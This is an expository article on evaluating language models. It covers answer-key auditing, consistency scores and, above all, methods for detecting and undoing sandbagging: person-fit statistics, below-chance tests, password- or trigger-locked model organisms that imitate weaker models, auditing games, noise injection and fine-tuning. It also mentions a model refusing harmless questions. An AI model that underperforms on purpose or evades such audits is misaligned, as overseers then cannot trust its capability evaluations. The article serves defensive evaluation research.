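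Item response theory can also find errors in the answer key. Better models should be more likely to give the listed answer, so a question they get "wrong" more often than weaker models do is suspicious. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version of the formula with a floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

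For each question, they compared the best fit with d set to 1, where a sufficiently able model would always agree with the answer key, to the best fit with d set to 0, where it never would. They used 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions that most favoured the second fit, 95% had a wrong answer in the key. The benchmarks had copied some of these errors from older datasets.

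Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the answer keys in this check by weighing responses from several strong models. If those models share an error, the check could flag a correct key as wrong. A wrong answer key can mark down a test-taker who knows better, just as a weak chess engine can mark down a stronger player.

### Best performance and consistency

An ability estimate, like an Elo rating, describes typical performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models reach their usual level on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times.

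If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with five correct answers out of six has an 83% chance of success on one try. It is certain to succeed at least once in four picks, because only one of the six answers is wrong, but it has only a 5/15, or 33%, chance of succeeding all four times. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in a row.

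| Model | One try | At least once in four | Four out of four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 tries at a question right 0.978^16, or 70%, of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. For the same reason, extra tries barely help it, while they help weaker models more.

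Kelly and colleagues contrast the 86% with a best performance of 100%, which means that the top models gave at least one correct answer in every family. This comparison overstates the gap, because a model can score 100% while always failing three of the four questions in each family. The five best models answered 97–98% of individual questions correctly at least once in four tries.

The results also do not show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested people repeatedly. People answered 91% of the first questions in each family correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the questions are not typical. Across 19 types of question, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Evaluators should therefore be wary of rating models with difficulties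 estimated from human test-takers.

The figure a capability evaluator needs depends on how someone would use the model. If the concern is help with a cyberattack, the most relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in as many tries as an attacker could make. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failures have only minor consequences. If the attacker gets only one try, or cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the single-try figure is more relevant.

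To judge whether a model can work unattended, for example by monitoring other AI systems, an evaluator needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. Single-try scores can hide large differences in this reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29.4 points below it on the strictest measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

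All of these figures also depend on the model's settings. On the strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% at low reasoning effort and 68% at maximum effort. Evaluators should test a model at its highest effort to find the best it can do, and at the setting its users will have to find how reliable it will be in practice.

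## Detecting deliberate underperformance from the pattern of answers

Evaluators look for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by searching for mistakes that don't fit a model's apparent level, much as statisticians look for chess cheating by searching for moves that are too good for a player's rating. A truly weak model misses the hard questions first and still answers most of the easy ones correctly. A strong model that fails on purpose may miss some questions that a weak model would have answered correctly. The total score doesn't show which questions a model missed, just as a count of engine matches doesn't show where in a game a player's good moves occurred.

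### The person-fit statistic

Person-fit measures how well one test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers agrees with their estimated ability. One of the most popular versions is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams published in 1985. Item response theory supplies P_i, the chance that someone of this ability answers question i correctly. With X_i equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

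l = Σ [X_i × ln P_i + (1 − X_i) × ln(1 − P_i)]

and l_z is the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its expected value:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is an unlikely one for the estimated ability. Suppose a test-taker's chances on five questions are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10. The expected log-likelihood is −1.96 and its standard deviation is 1.32. Two patterns with three right answers then look very different:

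| Pattern | Likelihood | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the three easiest questions | 0.431 | −0.84 | +0.85 |
| Wrong on the easiest, right on the next three | 0.010 | −4.63 | −2.03 |

Both totals are close to the expected 3.05, but the first pattern is 44 times as likely as the second. Five questions are still too few to judge whether a test-taker is deliberately underperforming. By exact calculation, an honest test-taker gets an l_z of −2.03 or lower about 4.7% of the time, more than twice as often as the bell curve predicts. The questions also need to vary in difficulty. If every question had the same chance of success, all patterns with three right answers would be equally likely and have the same l_z.

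In practice, evaluators estimate ability from the same answers that they are checking. The estimate moves toward whatever the test-taker did, so the answers look less surprising than they should. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, reviews the problem and a correction that Tom Snijders proposed in 2001. Without the correction, l_z varies less than the standard bell curve even on long tests, so evaluators who use the ordinary cutoffs flag too few people. The corrected variance is

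Var(l) − (Σ P_i′ × w_i)² / I

where w_i is ln(P_i/(1 − P_i)), P_i′ is how fast the chance of success rises with ability, and I is the information the test gives about ability. In the example, with a discrimination of 1 for every question, the variance falls only from 1.74 to 1.68, because the easy and hard questions nearly cancel in the sum. On a test that is mostly easy for the test-taker, they would not cancel and the correction would be larger.

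### Selective and uniform sandbagging

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) applied l_z to language models. It fitted the two-parameter model to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Most of the benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Others measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones and whether it answers truthfully.

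The sandbagging test used 196 requests from HarmBench, where refusing a harmful request counts as the right answer. Models were told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This imitates a model that behaves more safely under test than in ordinary use, so it raises the score. The test therefore does not cover models that hide their capability, though in both cases the answers misrepresent the model's usual behaviour.

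The extra caution applied to every request, only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also varied how they worded the instruction. They set the cutoff at −0.87, the value that 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below, which fixes the false-positive rate at 10%. On a standard bell curve the same cutoff would be −1.28. These are the runs that l_z flagged:

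| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest harm category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

A selectively cautious model refuses requests that models of its overall strictness usually accept, and accepts others that they usually refuse. No single level of strictness makes that pattern likely. If a model is more cautious about everything, its estimated strictness rises and its answers look normal for a stricter model. By the same reasoning, a model that failed only questions about pathogens would stand out more than one that underperformed evenly across a whole test.

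With only ten runs, a test with a true detection rate of 74% would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high to justify accusing a model of sandbagging. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively and the test catches 90% of those, only about 8% of the flagged models are sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues present the 10% as a choice about how many honest models an auditor is willing to re-examine, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

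### Comparing a model with its earlier results

To catch uniform sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a second test. The auditor gives the model 40 questions, estimates its ability, and flags the model if this estimate differs from an earlier one by more than the smallest difference detectable with 40 questions at that ability level.

Uniform caution moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units. On a question with a discrimination of 1, a shift of that size raises the chance of refusing from 50% to 84%. Selective caution moved the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35 units. The ability-shift test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all those under the plain and persona instructions that l_z had missed. At least one of the two tests flagged 94–97% of runs in every group. But an auditor who acts on either flag also gets the false positives of both tests, so the false-positive rate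 is at least 10%.

The test requires an earlier estimate of the same model's skill, on the same scale, from when the model behaved normally, so it does not work for a model's first evaluation. If the model sandbagged in the earlier evaluation too, there is no shift to find. An estimate from a previous version is a weaker baseline, because the developer's changes may have altered the model's ability.

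### Scoring below chance

A score far below chance can reveal deliberate underperformance without a baseline. Clinical psychologists use forced-choice tests to check whether a patient is faking memory loss or a sensory deficit. Each question has two possible answers, so a patient who truly can't tell them apart will get about half right by guessing. A patient who gets far fewer right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them.

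The same reasoning works with more options. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser expects 25 right answers with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.33. Ten right answers give

z = (10 − 25) / 4.33 = −3.5

A guesser would score that low only about once in 7,300 tries. Bigler (2014), in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, treats a score significantly below chance as the definitive psychometric sign of malingering (faking an impairment).

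The test's weakness is that it misses many fakers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40–60% of people who are faking and correctly clears about 95% of honest performers. About 40% of fakers say they chose wrong answers. Another 45–50% guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

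Orthey and colleagues studied this second strategy by asking 73 people to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials. In the standard version of the test, the total score could not separate them from simulated guessers. The order of their answers exposed some of them, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong about 60% of the time instead of 50%. A program that draws random numbers would not have this habit. Judged by the number of switches, a randomly chosen faker looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser 69% of the time.

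Varying the difficulty of the questions can also reveal faking. Orthey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Frederick and Foster with 100 puzzles, ranging from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest participants did worse as the puzzles got harder. Participants faking an impairment scored below chance on the easy puzzles and rose toward chance on the hard ones, a pattern that should also give a very low l_z.

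Scores between chance and a normal result are much harder to interpret. Bigler reports that as many as 20% of patients with brain injuries may fall in this range. One patient with visible damage to the frontal lobe, which affects motivation, scored 78% on a test with a pass mark of 85%. Bigler argues that such a patient's lack of effort may be a symptom of the injury. A low score from an AI model is ambiguous in the same way.

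### Favoured answer positions

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether small language models score below chance when told to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, from physics to law. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61–89% of questions. Llama did change its answers, but mostly by favouring E and F, which it chose 58% of the time regardless of the right answer. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

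Two of the models could have avoided the right answers. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Phi scored 3–8%, and Qwen scored 2–5% in three subjects and 12% in law. Llama never fell below 10%. The instruction to "underperform" is vague, and consistently choosing wrong answers is only one of many ways to follow it.

The options were in the same order throughout, so Llama may have chosen E and F because of the answers listed there. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this on the same 2,000 questions by rotating each list of options by one to nine places, which gave every answer a new letter.

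| Llama-3-8B, told to underperform | Original order | Rotated order |
|---|---|---|
| Chose E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Chose F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| Chose G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Llama still preferred the same letters after the rotation. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. Without the instruction to underperform, it was right on 38% of all questions.

The result was less clear on individual questions. Cacioli had predicted that a model following position would give the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions. Llama did so on only 37%, and on 20% it chose its original answer under the new letter. The instruction seems to create a strong overall preference for certain letters, with the content still affecting which questions get them. Rotation also can't separate a preference for the letter E from a preference for the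 fifth place in a list.

An evaluator could look for such preferences without knowing any right answers. But only one of the three models showed a clear preference, and Cacioli did not measure how often other unusual instructions produce one in an honest model. Phi's apparent preference for J did not recur in the follow-up.

Larger models can score far below chance. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a stated percentage of their ability.

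| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250. Gan and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same letter every time scores whatever share of the answer key that letter has, so the proper comparison is not always 25%. The rarest letter here was D, at 23.7%, so even a model that always answered D would get about 59 right on average. Three is more than eight standard deviations below that. This shows that the answers depended on which option was correct, but not why they did. In this case, the models were following instructions.

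When Gan and colleagues instead told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner, it scored 32% and spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters. The below-chance test would not detect this underperformance, because guessing would score about 25%.

### The mistakes of a weaker model

Gan and colleagues also compared an artificially weakened model with a naturally weaker one. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on answers from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, then adjusted the strength of the training's effect until the two models had similar scores. They divided the multiple-choice questions into thirds by difficulty, which they had estimated beforehand.

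| Model | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 88.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
| Weakened 4B model | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| Smaller 1.7B model | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

The weakened model failed more easy questions than the smaller one but solved far more of the hard ones, a pattern that could not be seen from its overall score. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the questions were classed as hard based on the answers of six models, which included the smaller model but not the weakened one.

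The weakened model also favoured the letter D, although the smaller model's answers had been spread almost evenly. It chose D 46% of the time at the matched score, and at much lower scores D accounted for up to 97% of its new errors. Two Llama models weakened in the same way favoured A. No natural model in the comparison chose any letter more than 30% of the time.

Most of the loss came from a nearly constant boost to the model's preference for answer D. When Gan and colleagues estimated this boost on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half, accuracy rose from 53% to 73%. But the same step would help a developer trying to hide the sandbagging, since it cut the share of D answers from 70% to 13% while leaving the model well below its original score.

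The weakened model's errors looked more natural, closely resembling the smaller model's, in a task where it had to call software tools in a set format and had no answer letter to favour. On the reasoning questions, people who classified individual errors, for example as a wrong method or a misreading, also found almost the same mixture in both models, and the difference was visible only in the totals.

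### Asking the same question in different words

*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes checking whether a model answers paraphrases of the same question inconsistently. The idea is that a model that lacks an ability fails in the same way each time, while a model that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may differ. The method compares the meanings of the answers and needs no training examples of deliberate underperformance.

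Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that this method caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate. A detector trained on deceptive and honest text caught 89% when the two kinds of answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise the models' styles. Another approach used a trusted model to rate how suspicious an answer was, but it tended to give wrong answers high ratings. That is a serious fault in a sandbagging test, because an honest weak model gives many wrong answers.

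An honest model may also answer inconsistently when it is guessing. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses the stability of an answer under changes of context as a sign that the answer is well supported. If that is right, a guess may change when the wording changes. An evaluator would therefore need to know how much honest models vary on questions of the same difficulty.

### Innocent causes of odd patterns

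Many ordinary faults also make a model miss easy questions or answer surprisingly hard ones. A cautious model may refuse an easy chemistry question because it mentions a poison. A model may answer a very hard question correctly because the question appeared in its training data. The answer key may be wrong, so that more capable models are marked wrong for giving the right answer.

Formatting errors are especially damaging because they have little to do with difficulty. If the grading software could not read the answer to the easiest question in the five-question example, the l_z of +0.85 would fall to −1.4, assuming the ability estimate stayed the same. One error matters much less in a long test, but formatting errors can be common. Pleiss and colleagues' software could not read 14% of Claude's chess answers.

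Length limits can also make a model look weaker than it is by cutting off long answers. On one coding benchmark, Gan and colleagues measured a drop of 43 points in the weakened model's accuracy, but the drop was only 32 points when they counted every cut-off answer as correct. When two people classified the apparent mistakes of the weakened and smaller models, they found that about 17% were actually correct answers.

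The service that runs a model can also change the model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly sent the same questions to the same services and found that a typical service's results differed from its earlier ones on 2.8% of items. The figure was 25% on a benchmark with a less stable grading method. One service's results on that benchmark differed from those of two months before on 34% of items, far more than repeated sampling could explain, so something about the model or how the provider ran it had changed. An auditor who relied on the older results could mistake such a change for sandbagging.

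Evaluators can check for most of these faults by counting refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, reading the cut-off answers, replacing questions that may have leaked, and repeating the test to see which results hold.

Uneven training is harder to deal with. A model trained mainly on code may solve difficult programming problems and fail easy history questions, which looks odd if the evaluator assumes one general ability. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, a single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. An evaluator can avoid false positives by estimating a separate ability for each subject. But this also hides sandbagging on a whole subject, because the model then has a low estimated ability in that subject and a normal-looking pattern of answers within it.

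### Copying a weaker model

A person-fit test can detect sandbagging only if the answers differ from those of a truly weaker model. If a strong model reproduces a weaker model's answers exactly, the two have the same person-fit statistic (l_z), choose each answer letter at the same rate as each other, and respond identically to paraphrased questions. Any test that uses only those answers will flag both models equally often, so its power is no higher than its false-positive rate, however many questions the evaluator adds.

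A developer can come close to this in practice. Gan and colleagues' simple training left a visible preference for one letter. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a model trained to match a weaker model's outputs more closely was not detected from its answers. The ability-shift test could still expose such a model if the evaluator had an earlier result from a test on which it did not deliberately underperform. Without one, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the answers, or a way to make the model perform better.

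## Recovering skill that a model does not show

A chess player's moves show a level the player can reach, but the player may be able to do better. Similarly, a language model's score on an evaluation is a lower bound on its capability.

With a model, unlike a player, evaluators can change the inputs while keeping everything else the same, read the values it computes internally, and retrain it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to bring out a dangerous skill. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse harmful requests. The other is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the dangerous task. If the score rises, so does the lower bound on the model's skill, but the true skill could be higher still because another method might do better.

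### Maia-2 set to play like a novice

Maia-2 is a network that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. When its rating input is low, it predicts a beginner's blunders. In *Playing Dumb*, researchers at the University of Toronto asked whether the network at low settings no longer represents important facts about the position, or still represents them but does not use them. They could compare its 11 rating settings directly because the position and the network's weights stayed the same.

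They studied positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting, switched to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and kept choosing it at every setting above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions qualified.

The researchers then defined 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight is pinned to its king. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the low-setting move failed to address at least one concept that the high-setting move addressed. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. They tested the probes on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, so guessing would be right half the time.

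The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and a typical probe's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest, so the network stores the information in nearly the same form when it plays badly.

This is weaker evidence of chess knowledge than it may seem. All 172 concepts describe the current board, and none requires looking ahead. The rating also enters the network only after a separate component has processed the board, so it is not very surprising that basic facts about the board survive at every setting. A probe can also find information that the network never uses to choose a move.

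To test whether the information could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the output layer, the final step that converts internal values into a choice of move. It contains 8.2% of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough positions, using the best moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting as the correct answers. In another experiment, they left the network's weights alone and amplified internal features associated with the concept. These are the shares of best moves on new positions:

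| Rating setting | Unchanged | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features instead gave only 16.3% accuracy in the lowest band. The retrained layers still reached 80.0% accuracy in that band when the researchers trained them only on the network's states from the highest setting.

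The researchers kept only positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest skill setting and succeeded at the highest, so its accuracy is 0% at the lowest setting and 100% at the highest by design. The rise from 14.4% to 82.8% therefore does not show how much Maia-2 would improve in ordinary games. It also can't show whether retraining would uncover skill beyond the highest setting, because the sample leaves out every position that Maia-2 fails there. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging could not select questions this way, because doing so requires knowing what the model can do at its best.

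The retrained layers may also have learned something simpler than how to use a concept. In the training positions for each concept, the best move always involves that concept. If the concept is a badly defended enemy piece on e5, a layer could do much better on those positions by generally favouring captures on e5. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the unchanged network at every band except the lowest. The researchers see this as a sign that each layer recovered knowledge of one concept, but a narrow preference for certain moves would produce a similar result.

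Still, the low-setting states contain enough information for much better moves than Maia-2 makes from them. *Playing Dumb* does not conclude that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer from one means it is hiding something.

### The UK auditing game

Maia-2 plays weakly because its input explicitly specifies weak play. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find models whose weakness was hidden. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were benign. Some models also had odd but harmless behaviors, such as switching languages.

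A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science, cybersecurity and tic-tac-toe, and the auditors had a small, trusted model for comparison. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. This is how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

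| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on cybersecurity only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably exaggerated their confidence, because to win they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign one was.

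In the first phase, they flagged all three benign models and recommended only Cedar as safe to deploy. Black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, did not expose Cedar because it imitated a weaker model so well. Changing the prompts made detection harder, because benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes after irrelevant additions such as Bible verses.

Yew was the small trusted model, altered to look larger. The auditors expected more of it, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. Wrong baselines cause the opposite error in chess, where an honest player with an outdated low rating seems to play too well.

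The deception probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless phrasing in other models, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

Retraining worked much better. For each test, the auditors trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem. This always raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with its secret trigger. After the game, the researchers found that retraining would have exposed Oak too, since it raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity test by 35 percentage points, but the auditors had run out of time. The second-phase score therefore partly reflects the deadline.

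But benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 points better with its trigger, so a gain of that size can't distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which would tend to exaggerate every model's gain.

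To restore a model's performance on a test, a demonstration usually had to come from that test. Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task, improved very little on it after demonstrations of other tasks, but one science demonstration raised Cedar's cybersecurity score by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore either model's performance.

The exercise involved too few models to estimate a detection rate. The first team had also trained its models directly to underperform, and a model that sandbags without being trained to might be harder to restore to full performance.

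### Noise injection

In 2024, researchers proposed detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise usually makes a model perform worse. If the model is sandbagging, though, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the skill, so the score may rise.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a version of this test, run on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game. It divides the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. A model that starts at 50% would reach 54.7% in the first case and 51.9% in the second. The ratio was about 2 in models that had only been instructed to underperform. The ratio tends to exceed 1 by luck, because it uses the best of several noisy results.

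Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, give another reason why honest models may improve when noise is added. They made random changes to the weights of ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a greater share of these changes improved the score on a given task. A change that helped with one task often hurt another, and some of the gains came from better formatting. Noise injection may therefore produce the most false positives in large models, which are also the most likely to have dangerous skills.

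### Changing a model's internal values

Deliberate changes to a model's internal values have a mixed record. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested ways of restoring skills that models revealed only when given a password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, prompts with worked examples worked fairly well, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the internal values, was ineffective.

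Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) later did much better in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* by setting one component of the model's internal state to the level found in honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning. They found that the lock opens only when this component passes a threshold, which may explain why ordinary steering often fails.

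Their method also recovered hazardous knowledge after they calibrated it on grade-school science questions, so an evaluator may not need dangerous examples. But which component to change depends on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the sandbagging, and an auditor may not know the cause. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that anyone who can make such changes has access to the model's weights and could usually fine-tune the model instead.

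These methods would still be useful if they did not change the performance of honest models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that changing selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, revealed hidden skill with minimal effect on accuracy when models answered honestly. If this held for unfamiliar models, an accuracy gain from changing attention heads would be much stronger evidence of sandbagging than a gain from fine-tuning.

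### Revealing a skill or teaching one

When a score rises after training, the training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Oak gained 35 points on the cybersecurity test from one demonstration, but only 13 from its secret trigger. Either the trigger left some of Oak's skill unused, or the demonstration taught it something. In tic-tac-toe, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied the same way, so a single demonstration was enough to teach a model to win by repeating the moves it had seen.

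Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns during training. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer, measured in bits. If the model gives four options equal probability, the surprise is 2 bits. The excess description length is

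EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the surprise at the i-th example, n is the number of examples and L is the trained model's average surprise on new questions.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options and both end with an average surprise of 0.2 bits, or about 87% probability on the right answer. Over 100 examples, that final level would total 20 bits, which is subtracted from each model's actual total to get its EDL. The first model reaches the final level after one example, so its total is 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits and its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples and averages 1.1 bits, so its total is 110 bits and its EDL is 90 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, even though both end with the same score.

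A single example may help so much because it indicates which of the model's existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example can show which kind of response the evaluator wants. *Bits That Count*, a companion study, found that revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

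A low EDL may only mean that the skill is easy to teach, as with a fixed sequence of tic-tac-toe moves, and not that the model already had it. A model may also improve quickly by learning the required answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so evaluators should use the same method for all the models they compare.

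Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by limiting what training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Changing so few parameters can add little new knowledge, so a large gain under this limit is better evidence of an existing skill than a gain from full fine-tuning.

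*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations can add different amounts of information depending on whether they are human answers, the results of a search or a model's own filtered answers, even when the training procedure is the same. Maia-2's new output layers learned from moves that Maia-2 had already found, whereas the demonstrations in the auditing game came from a stronger model and so could have contained new information.

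Another check is to sample many answers from the model before training it. If the model already solves a problem occasionally, training may only be making that solution more common. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that reinforcement learning mostly has this effect, but its own training method also increased the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in many tries. The check is of little use for multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, or for a sandbagging model that never gives its best answer.

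The most direct control is to give the same training to models known to be honest. Suppose they gain 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A 12-point gain by the suspect model would then be within the normal range, but a 35-point gain would need another explanation. The comparison models need to resemble the suspect in size, training and starting score. The trusted model in the auditing game was much smaller than the models behind Cedar and Oak, so its gains were a poor guide to what an honest model of their size would gain.

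A lack of improvement after training can also be misleading. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training a model on another model's written reasoning can lower its performance. That drop could cancel out a gain from recovered skill.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do may not have to decide whether it was sandbagging. Training that removes sandbagging only has to stop models from underperforming, so it doesn't matter if honest models improve too. In detection, every honest model that improves is a potential false positive. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train models on demonstrations of the test itself for now. Detection is still important because a model that hides its abilities on purpose may be untrustworthy in other ways.

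A score taken after such training measures what the model can do with a little more training, which may be more than the original model could do under any prompt. This is the relevant score if people who might misuse the model can also fine-tune it. If they can only prompt it, the score may overstate the risk.

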